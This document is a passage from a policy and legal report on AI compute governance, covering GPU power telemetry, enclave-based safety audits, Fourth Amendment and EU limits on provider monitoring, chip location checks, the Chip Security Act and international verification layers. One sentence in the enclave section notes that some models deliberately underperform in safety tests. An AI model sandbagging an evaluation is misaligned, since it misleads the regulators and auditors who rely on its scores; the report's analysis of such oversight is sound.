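In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for measurements that would still be informative if neither the chip nor its host computer could be trusted. The method is to time certain calculations and memory operations, since a busy chip responds differently from an idle one. Tamper-resistant chips might eventually provide readings that an operator could not alter. Until then, a regulator that does not trust the operator needs its own instrument, such as a probe on the power supply, as well as access to the building and probably on-site inspectors to protect the equipment.

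#### Checking against a declaration

A regulator with its own probe could check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared, which is a simpler question than whether the chip is training. Kimpson had the operator declare what a chip would be doing, recorded the current while the chip did that work, and then looked for anything that did not match. This method needs no examples of forbidden work to learn from.

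Kimpson tested the monitor on one H200 GPU with a small model. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked unlike the declared work. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

At the test's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these if they came from single chips at random, since a large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once. The test provides little evidence about false alarms on a busy chip, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours.

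The list of declared work must also be complete. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor treated all of it as suspicious. Some other mistakes in the recordings made the monitor miss hidden training with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made and occasionally run a known training job to check that the monitor still detected it. A cloud company with thousands of customers could hardly declare and record every kind of job, but a company running a few models on its own chips might be able to.

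An alarm means only that the chip did something the operator had not declared, and the operator might have had a good reason to change its plans. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, where inspectors ask for an explanation before they accuse anyone of a violation.

#### Power is a poor measure of quantity

For rented chips, the provider's bills give a regulator a good upper limit on how much computation took place. For a company's own chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings are a weak substitute for bills. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the values involved and the chip's speed setting, none of which an outside meter can measure.

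Researchers measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format. This is a cautious theoretical limit, but in practice the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

The worst case fell to about 6% when the verifier could rerun the declared work and place other restrictions on the operator. So an outside meter can help detect undeclared training, but a regulator will probably need the operator's cooperation to learn how large the run was.

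### Proving facts about a job without revealing it

Power readings cannot show what data a developer used, which model it is serving to customers, or whether it ran a particular safety test. For instance, they might not show whether the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models applied, because training a model on DNA could draw about the same power as training one on novels.

Someone could inspect the code and data, but developers do not want to show them to a cloud company that may also be a competitor. Confidential computing might avoid this problem. It runs a job inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of the computer that the hardware seals off from the rest. The enclave's memory is encrypted, and the company that owns the machine does not have the key.

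An enclave can also prove what is running inside it, through a process called attestation. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip. An outsider can check the signature with the manufacturer and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program.

#### A safety test in an enclave

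Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to use this for safety tests. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer's model gives dangerous answers, but the developer will not hand over the model and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret. The developer and the auditor both check the enclave's attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.

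The enclave runs the test and produces a score. The hardware signs a statement containing the score and the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log. Neither side has seen the other's secrets. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave too, users can check that its fingerprint matches the one in the log. This would address a gap in ordinary audits, where a developer could pass the test with one model and release another.

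The prototype worked but was extremely slow. It ran a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens (fragments of words) a second, compared with about 200 for the same model on a GPU without an enclave.

Newer hardware has removed most of that slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran jobs on eight B200s with and without confidential computing. It slowed well-configured inference by about 1–3% and training by 10–13%. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they tested only one machine. A 10% delay would add about 12 days to a four-month training run, which a developer would notice but could probably tolerate if the law required it.

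#### Training data

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to training data in *PAL\*M*. A large dataset does not fit inside an enclave's memory, and training software reads it in random order. Their system fingerprints each record as the enclave reads it and combines the fingerprints so that their order doesn't affect the result. They built it on an Nvidia H100 and an Intel processor, and it added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

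The system can also attest to statistics about a dataset. In principle, an enclave could count how much of the data consisted of biological sequences and report only the percentage. The regulator would have to approve the counting program but would not need to see the data.

An enclave can prove that a developer ran a particular job, but not that it ran no others. Billing records could partly make up for this. If the jobs a developer has proved account for nearly all the chip-hours it rented, few are left for a secret training run on those machines. Attestation also doesn't fix a flawed test. Schnabl and colleagues note that some models deliberately underperform in tests, and an enclave would still sign the misleading score.

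#### What is available now

Some of this technology is already on the market. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a list anyone can check of the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. But according to *Beyond Training*, the main AI companies do not offer Nvidia's confidential computing through the services their customers use to access models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it reviews.

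Confidential computing would hide even more from the provider than ordinary cloud services do. Nvidia's version switches off some detailed performance measurements so that they cannot leak secrets. But it does not noticeably change how much energy the chips use, so a provider could probably still classify jobs by their power draw, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Enclaves are also less secure against whoever owns the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, disclosed in 2025, that extracted secrets from enclaves using a device attached to the computer's memory. The attacker has to install the device by hand, which would be very difficult for a customer renting a machine in a guarded data centre, but the company that runs the data centre could do it at any time. A regulator could therefore put a fair amount of trust in an enclave's reports on OpenAI's work in a Microsoft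 data centre, but less in its reports on Microsoft's own work.

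## Legal limits on monitoring customers through their provider

A cloud provider already has its customers' billing records, can take measurements from the machines they rent, and may be able to open their files. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches, is the main limit on the US government's power to make a provider collect this information and hand it over.

Under the Constitution, officials conduct a search when they intrude on something that a person reasonably expects to keep private. If they are searching for evidence of a crime, they generally need a warrant, which a judge can issue only on probable cause. Renting 25,000 chips does not establish probable cause, so a scheme that monitors every large customer has to rely mostly on information that officials can collect without a warrant.

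### How the third-party doctrine has narrowed

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer could not reasonably expect privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily shown them to the bank. It took the same view of dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Under this "third-party doctrine", people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they choose to share with a company. If the doctrine covered everything on a provider's machines, the Fourth Amendment would hardly limit monitoring of the provider's customers.

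The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), after police ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records without a warrant. It held that this was a search because location records reveal far more about someone's life than cheques do, and because people can hardly manage without a phone and so do not share these records in any ordinary sense.

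In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine again. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained two hours of Okello Chatrie's location data from Google. The government argued that two hours was too short to matter and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on the tracking service. The majority rejected both arguments and compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when they keep them on Google's servers.

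The majority did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, although Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wondered whether it meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". Some state courts had been applying the doctrine broadly. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to a 2025 decision by Pennsylvania's highest court that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. That decision may be hard to defend after *Chatrie*.

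### Bills, hardware readings and code

A provider's billing and identity records resemble a bank's deposit slips. In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025), Lu expects records of compute purchased and used to fall outside the Fourth Amendment, because providers keep them for routine business purposes. Several appeals courts have held that internet addresses also fall outside it. In 1974, the Supreme Court rejected the banks' own Fourth Amendment challenge to the Bank Secrecy Act, so a similar law for compute providers might also survive. But a provider has some rights in its own records. In 2015, the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object first.

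Hardware readings are probably unprotected too, if the provider already takes them to keep its machines running. The law is less clear if the government requires the provider to collect more. Providers routinely measure power once a second, but a probe that samples the current 10 million times a second would be installed only for the regulator. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some detailed readings could reveal information about a customer's data.

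A customer might cite *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house by measuring its heat from outside. A data centre is not a home, and the provider owns the machines, so the comparison may well fail. If it succeeded, taking only brief readings would not help the government, because Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on how much information officials obtain.

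Code and data have the strongest protection. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a trial judge's reasons for finding no expectation of privacy in a man's private Google Drive files. A company renting 25,000 chips has an even better claim than a person using a phone that it never really shared its data, since its contract keeps the provider out and it may have encrypted the data and kept the key. The government could reply that the company is nothing like a phone user. Lu compares encrypting data and keeping the key to locking a briefcase, while the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which the police are free to translate. After *Chatrie*, customers may not need to show that encryption is like a lock.

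Providers' terms of service could ask customers to consent to inspection. Courts disagree about whether accepting such terms waives Fourth Amendment rights, and Lu finds nothing in the terms of Amazon, Microsoft or Google that clearly warns customers of monitoring for law enforcement. A frontier developer reads and negotiates its contract, so its consent would be more meaningful than a phone user's, though a law requiring every provider to include the same clause would weaken that consent.

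The Fourth Amendment also gives little protection to foreigners abroad who have no substantial connection with the United States. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, so it was less open to a Fourth Amendment challenge than if it had covered Americans. It is less clear how much protection an Irish company would have if it trained its model in Virginia.

### When a provider acts for the state

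The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies. Google can scan its users' files, and if it finds something illegal, the police can repeat the search without a warrant. The police must not learn anything the company had not already discovered, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment Contributes*. If the company was acting as the government's agent, its search counts as the government's own and the Fourth Amendment applies.

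Most of the relevant cases concern child sexual abuse material. Google calculates a digital fingerprint of each file and compares it with the fingerprints of known images. The D.C. Circuit (2026) noted that the law does not require Google to look for this material, but does require it to report any it actually knows about. Other appeals courts have relied on this difference between searching and reporting. In 2020, the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent because Congress had required it to report the material but not to search for it. The Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose for scanning.

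Federal appeals courts use different tests to decide whether a company's search counts as a government search. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits ask whether the company performed a public function, acted under government compulsion or cooperated with the government. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. A company may have both motives, and few cases address that situation.

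Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would not have made providers state agents, because it would have required them to report training runs they already knew about, without searching for others. A law that required them to scan customers' training data would be much more likely to make them state agents. None of the three largest providers is publicly known to examine the models its customers train, so they could hardly claim that they would have scanned the data without the law.

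Whether a provider is a state agent matters only if it examines something private. If a law required providers to classify workloads from routine power readings, they would be acting for the government but probably not conducting a search. If it required them to scan training data, they would almost certainly be doing both.

#### Following up a flag

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether an official may open a customer's files without a warrant after a provider's software flags them. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a government agent violated the Fourth Amendment by viewing email attachments that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had opened. The Second Circuit reached a similar conclusion in 2024. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed such viewing, partly because matching a file's digital fingerprint to that of a known file is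 so reliable that opening the file merely confirms the match. This reasoning does not apply to a workload classifier, because an official who opened the customer's files would learn much more than the flag revealed. The classifier's output can be evidence that a customer is training a model, but not of what the model can do.

The legal consequences of an unconstitutional search may be mild. Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024) reports that the Second Circuit still upheld the trial judge's refusal to exclude the evidence. Losing evidence for a criminal trial may also matter little to a regulator that wants to stop a training run, but the customer could ask a court to halt the inspections.

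Some searches are also reasonable without a warrant. *Chatrie* does not rule them out in emergencies. In 1989, the Supreme Court upheld federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. It treated private railways' tests as government searches but accepted them because their purpose was safety, not prosecution. A government could defend inspections of frontier training in the same way, but it would have to explain why it needed to go through the provider when it could inspect the developer directly.

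### What the Stored Communications Act adds

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects some information that the Fourth Amendment does not. It applies to companies that offer storage or computer processing to the public, which includes ordinary cloud services but perhaps not a data centre built for a single tenant. These companies may not voluntarily give the government a customer's files or records about the customer, except in listed circumstances such as consent or an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

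The government can compel disclosure, but what it needs depends on the information:

- a subpoena for basic details, such as the customer's name, means of payment and length of service
- a court order for more detailed records, based on specific facts that make them relevant to a criminal investigation
- in practice, a warrant for files and messages.

These procedures suit an investigation of a particular customer but not a standing duty to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP, because those reports would include usage records about customers nobody suspects of a crime. Congress wrote an exception into the Act for reports of child abuse material and could do the same for compute. Without such an exception, a provider could argue that an agency's reporting rule conflicts with the Act.

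The Act does not stop providers from sharing usage records with one another, so they could pool the records to detect training runs split across them. Sending the records to a central government body would be harder, and routing them through a private charity might not avoid the problem. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken by ECSPs to Rout Out*, the Second Circuit treats the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that collects reports of child abuse material, as a governmental entity for Fourth Amendment purposes.

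### The encryption dispute returns

Lu's main concern is a law that requires providers to report more than they can see. The 2024 proposal called for reports on models that could assist cyberattacks. To judge whether a model could do so, a provider might have to examine it, which a customer can prevent with encryption. Lu argues that such a law could force providers to build a backdoor, a deliberate way around their own security.

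A provider can still access data that a customer stores in encrypted form, because an ordinary chip has to decrypt the data before computing with it. The dispute is therefore mostly about confidential computing, which keeps the data protected during computation as well. A provider would probably need the chip maker's help to build a backdoor into it.

Lu considers the free speech of providers as well as the privacy of customers. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, which the First Amendment protects. Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise customers privacy, and their encryption software carries out that promise. Lu argues that if the government made them write software to defeat this encryption, they would be forced to express a view they reject. The government would then have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu doubts that a backdoor into every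 customer's data could pass this test, because few customers train dangerous models and those who do could add their own encryption.

The courts came close to ruling on this in 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone. Apple objected, partly on free speech grounds, but the FBI got into the phone another way.

The free speech argument looks weaker than the privacy one. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that performs a function, and a decryption tool that no outsider reads seems closer to the second kind. Since 1994, federal law has also required telephone companies to design their networks so that police can tap them. But the same law excuses a company from decrypting a customer's messages if it does not hold the key. Congress could follow that precedent and require providers served with a warrant to hand over what they can already read,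 while exempting encrypted workloads.

The First Amendment also limits what the government can make a provider report. The government can usually require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if doing so isn't too burdensome. Lu expects chip counts and dates to qualify, but not a provider's opinion of whether a model could help criminals. Legislators can easily avoid this problem by having providers report the numbers and letting officials judge the danger.

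### Can oversight manage without content?

Heim and colleagues have proposed a scheme that avoids most of these difficulties. They consider it unacceptable to give providers direct access to customers' code and data. Their scheme would instead rely on identity checks, billing records and hardware readings. It would focus on the few large corporations that rent enough compute to train a frontier model, and would have little effect on the millions of ordinary cloud users.

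Bills and readings can set an upper bound on how much computing a developer did and suggest whether it was training a model. They cannot confirm that the developer left dangerous biology out of its training data or tested the finished model properly. Lu favours limiting reports to objective usage figures, but accepts that the scheme becomes less useful as regulators receive less information.

A regulator that wants to check the training data or the safety tests should therefore get the evidence from the developer, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. If the law required developers to provide proof from a secure enclave in order to rent a large cluster, the disclosure would not be entirely voluntary, but it would be much narrower than a search of the developer's files.

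### Where European and trade-secret law change the answer

European law protects some of the records that are easiest to collect in the United States. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people, not companies. It mostly does not apply to a report that an Irish company used 69 million chip-hours, but it does apply to the names, home addresses and birth dates of the company's owners. A provider needs a legal basis to send those details to the US government, and a duty that exists only in American law does not count as a "legal obligation" under the GDPR.

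The European Union's highest court has struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' data well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the allied country where its customer is based, and that government could then share some of the information with the United States.

Collecting records about everyone is legally risky in Europe even if the records never leave it. In 2014, the same court struck down an EU law that made telephone companies retain data about all their customers' communications. Light identity checks on every cloud user could face a similar challenge, but thorough checks on a few companies that rent tens of thousands of chips would be easier to defend as proportionate.

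Trade-secret law mostly limits what officials can do with information after they receive it. EU law lets governments require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities. The US government may owe a company compensation if it publishes trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. The EU's Data Act also requires cloud providers to try to prevent foreign governments, including the US government, from obtaining even non-personal data held in the EU if handing it over would conflict with European law.

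### Provider duties from safest to most exposed

Courts have not settled how these rules apply to AI computing, so any ranking is a forecast. It assumes an American provider with American customers:

| Rank | Duty | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep billing and usage records | Very safe, since providers already do this for their own purposes |
| 2 | Verify the identity and owners of large customers | Safe, with a long precedent in banking |
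| 3 | Report large training runs by size and date | Probably constitutional, but needs an exception to the Stored Communications Act |
| 4 | Classify workloads from routine hardware readings | Probably not a search, though customers could challenge it |
| 5 | Install instruments to take more detailed readings | Uncertain, because the provider has no business need for them |
| 6 | Judge whether a customer's model is dangerous | Open to a free speech challenge, and may require a look at private data |
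| 7 | Search code and data without a warrant or real consent | Probably unconstitutional unless a court accepts a safety or emergency justification |
| 8 | Build a backdoor into encrypted workloads | Most exposed, with both privacy and free speech objections |

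## Checks built into chips and verification between states

Governments could get some of the information they want from the chips instead of from the companies that run them. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function inside a chip or server that reports or restricts its use. A few already exist, and researchers have designed many more. If these mechanisms were reliable enough, a regulator could require less from providers, and two rival governments might be able to check on each other without trusting either side's companies.

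### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Suppose an operator in Kuala Lumpur bought 1,000 B200s, and American officials want to know whether anyone has since shipped them to China. A trusted server in Singapore sends one of the chips a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key the manufacturer put inside it, and the server times the reply. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number stops anyone from reusing a recorded reply.

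Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a round trip between a server and a chip took 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. A round trip between Singapore and Hong Kong, which are about 2,600 km apart, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

Most errors make a chip seem farther away than it is. Cables take detours, routers hold data in queues, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so the signal could in theory return in 3 milliseconds, and a reply after 10 milliseconds would still rule out Hong Kong. But if congestion stretched the round trip to 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, and the officials could no longer rule out Hong Kong. A slow reply is therefore not evidence of smuggling. The officials can repeat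 the test and keep the fastest result, which is the one least delayed by congestion.

Other errors help a smuggler. If the server subtracts 2 milliseconds for signing, and the smuggler finds a way to sign almost instantly, the chip can be 200 km farther away than it appears. Radio signals also travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a chip with a microwave link could be 1,500 km away and still reply within 10 milliseconds.

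The most serious weakness is that a smuggler could extract the chip's secret key and load it onto an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer the server while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. If the key stayed in the chip, the smuggler would have to forward the server's messages to Shenzhen, and the replies would arrive too late.

With trusted servers in several cities, officials can narrow the location to the area where the circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That corresponds to a round-trip error of about a third of a millisecond. This is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. The method also works poorly near borders.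 Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in well under 2 milliseconds to show that a chip was still in Vietnam.

A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents B200s in Kuala Lumpur over the internet, the chips stay there and pass every check.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Senate's annual defence bill later included a companion version, according to an article on Mondaq. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the Act into the final defence package, Eastland reports. Congress has not yet passed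 the package, but it has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provision, which requires the mechanism to allow reliable checks, "to the maximum extent practicable", on whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce could choose location signals or periodic audits at the customer's site.

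The bill seems weaker than the location-verification law its supporters often describe. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's text does not force companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch, and that it accepts some existing security practices. The Secretary could also waive some of the requirements if they threatened American competitiveness. The version headed for the defence package requires "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", in Eastland's words, so monitoring inventory might still be enough to comply.

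The Chip Security Act would also require chip makers to tell the government about credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Act puts the legal burden mainly on chip makers and exporters, but an audit would need the data centre's operator to let inspectors in and account for each chip.

Rehman objects that an operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence beforehand. Commerce could fix this by ordering audits at random times or at very short notice, since the word "periodic" doesn't require a regular timetable.

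In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, questioned whether tracking is possible, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but before the end of November it announced that it would require many foreign customers to use a tool that tracks chips.

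### Nvidia as a monitor

Nvidia introduced that tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, mainly to help operators manage their machines. The operator installs an open-source program that sends readings such as power draw, chip use and location to Nvidia's cloud service. The program cannot switch chips off. The tool was voluntary when Jacobs described it in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. It was therefore unlikely to stop smuggling, because a smuggler would not install it.

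Nvidia has since made enrolment harder to refuse. By early November 2026, new cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the tool. Nvidia also began requiring partners to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

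On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and has created a team to assess the national security risk of its customers.

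For a neocloud in Malaysia, this is very close to a provider duty, except that a supplier imposes it. Nvidia has the same leverage over the neocloud that BIS uses in its November export rule.

The requirement is still vague. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the chips the requirement covers, or explained what happens to an operator who refuses. Nvidia also has not said whether BIS will see the data outside an audit. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, which is probably fewer than Colossus 2 alone contains.

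#### What a signature adds

Fleet Intelligence also relies on remote attestation. Here, the chip's signed statement is mainly used to show that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware (the basic software that controls it), rather than to verify a job in an enclave. According to Voltgrid News, this attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100 or H200.

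Checking chips' signatures would be a real improvement on counting servers. US prosecutors allege that a smuggling ring used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). They say the ring diverted about $510 million of equipment to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. No court has ruled on these allegations. A replica cannot sign with a real chip's key, so attestation would probably have exposed the alleged replicas.

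Nvidia also has a conflict of interest as a monitor, because it earns money from the customers it checks. Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's count may have been right, but the government should be able to repeat such a count without relying on the seller.

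### More ambitious designs

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes checks that might be built into future chips. The ideas came from a 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. A chip could keep a secure count of its operations and sign a report of the total, so that a regulator would not have to estimate it from bills. Encrypted connections between chips could show how many were working together, or limit that number.

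The most drastic design is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. If a regulator gave a chip of the H100's speed a signed licence for 10^21 operations, the chip would use it up in about a month at 40% utilisation and then stop until it received another. The chip could check the signature and count its operations without an internet connection. A stolen chip would soon stop working, but a hospital's chips could also stop if the regulator made a mistake or a hostile government gained control of the licences.

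Petrie and colleagues have proposed a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, which puts the checking in a separate device beside the AI chip. The device reads the data passing between chips and compares it with the work the operator declared. The guarantee is flexible because the parties could later change the rules the device checks. An earlier version of the proposal put more emphasis on sealing the whole server in a tamper-proof case and having it refuse forbidden work.

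Only the simpler mechanisms are in products today:

| Mechanism | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Location from signal delay | A chip's approximate location | Nvidia has built it, but its role in audits is unclear |
| Firmware attestation | Proof that a chip is genuine and unaltered | In products |
| Confidential computing | Secrecy during a job, and proof of what ran | In products, with known weaknesses |
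| Signed certificate for one job | Proof of how a chip produced a result | Limited open-source version |
| Complete record of a chip's jobs | Proof that the operator left nothing out | Design |
| Limits on connected chips | A cap on cluster size | Design |
| Offline licence | A chip that stops without permission | Design |
| FlexHEG | A check on declared work from outside the chip | Design |

New chip features don't affect the chips that operators already have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calculates that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government could require new features only on future chips, but it would have to wait for operators to retire the old ones.

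### When neither side trusts the other's companies

Suppose the United States and China agreed to test every frontier model for its ability to help people build weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely. An American regulator can check OpenAI's claims against Microsoft's records. Chinese inspectors could not rely on those records, because they would suspect that OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia were all covering for Washington. American inspectors would have the same worry about Chinese companies.

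Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, studied how two such states could check on each other. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts. The inspectors would have to establish four things:

- the operator really did the work it declared
- that work followed the rules
- the known data centres did no other large jobs
- nobody has a large hidden data centre.

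A state that wants to cheat will look for the check that is easiest to evade, so the agreement is only about as reliable as that check.

As a first step, companies that own or use thousands of AI chips would have to declare their clusters and what they did with them, including the models' weights, training data and code. Special hardware would let inspectors test this material without being able to copy it. The duty to declare would be much heavier than keeping billing records, and it would apply to companies' own machines as well as rented ones.

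Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. If fully implemented, each layer could be sufficient on its own, so inspectors would not depend on any single method.

#### Security features inside the chips

In the first layer, the chips would record their own work. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate for each job. The operator would need chips with security features, and would have to run the approved software and keep the certificates. Inspectors would also need access to randomly chosen chips to check for tampering.

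Checks built into chips could give the clearest view of what a chip did, but they are the hardest checks to trust. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related security features in 2024. Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. A rival state would also have to worry that the chip's designer had built in a secret way to falsify the record of what the chip did.

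#### Devices that read network traffic

The second layer would leave the AI chips unchanged and use network taps to copy a random sample of the data travelling between them. Inspectors would look for traffic that did not match the declared job. FlexHEGs are one version of this idea.

Operators would have to install the taps and either leave the traffic unencrypted or share the encryption key. The best taps would also require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips. An operator would reasonably fear that a device from a rival state could steal its model or sabotage its machines. The two states could therefore agree on a simple, public design, watch each other manufacture it, and take random samples apart.

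#### Training records and sensors

Another layer of verification builds on a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. A developer keeps a record of its training run, and inspectors later repeat randomly chosen parts of the run to see whether they get roughly the same results.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 116 days on 25,000 chips and saves the weights 10,000 times, about once every 17 minutes. Inspectors choose 60 intervals between saves at random. For each one, they start from the weights saved at its beginning, train on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the developer had faked 5% of the intervals, the chance of missing all the fakes would be 0.95^60, or a little under 5%. The inspectors would repeat only 0.6% of the computation, but a cluster of 250 chips would still need about 70 days to do so.

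The operator would have to store all these copies. For a model with a trillion parameters, the weights alone would take up about 20,000 terabytes. A developer might also try to forge a record of training that never took place, which inspectors would need further tests to detect.

The reruns confirm the declared training but do not reveal a second, secret run. To detect one, sensors would have to measure the chips' power draw and other physical signs, so that inspectors could check whether the declared work accounted for nearly all the computing. The tests on Nvidia's A100 chips showed that power draw is a poor measure of how much computing a chip does, so the sensors could miss a fairly small secret run. Operators would have to fit a sensor to each chip for the best results, or to each rack if inspectors accepted larger errors.

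Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors repeat the training on a "trusted cluster" that both states secure, since they would not want to use machines that the other state controlled. The inspecting state would supply and guard the chips, and the inspected state would control what information left the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar arrangement that combines verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

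#### People

The remaining three layers depend on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as the people who maintain the data centres.

A whistleblower programme would encourage employees to report violations. Operators would have to let employees see some of what the company had told inspectors, so that they could spot and report lies, and let them meet inspectors in person regularly. Separately, inspectors would interview employees and look for inconsistencies. The company would have to make its staff available, and the two states would agree on a narrow set of questions to protect trade secrets.

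National intelligence agencies provide the final layer of verification. They already use human sources, intercepted communications and hacking, which don't require the operator's cooperation.

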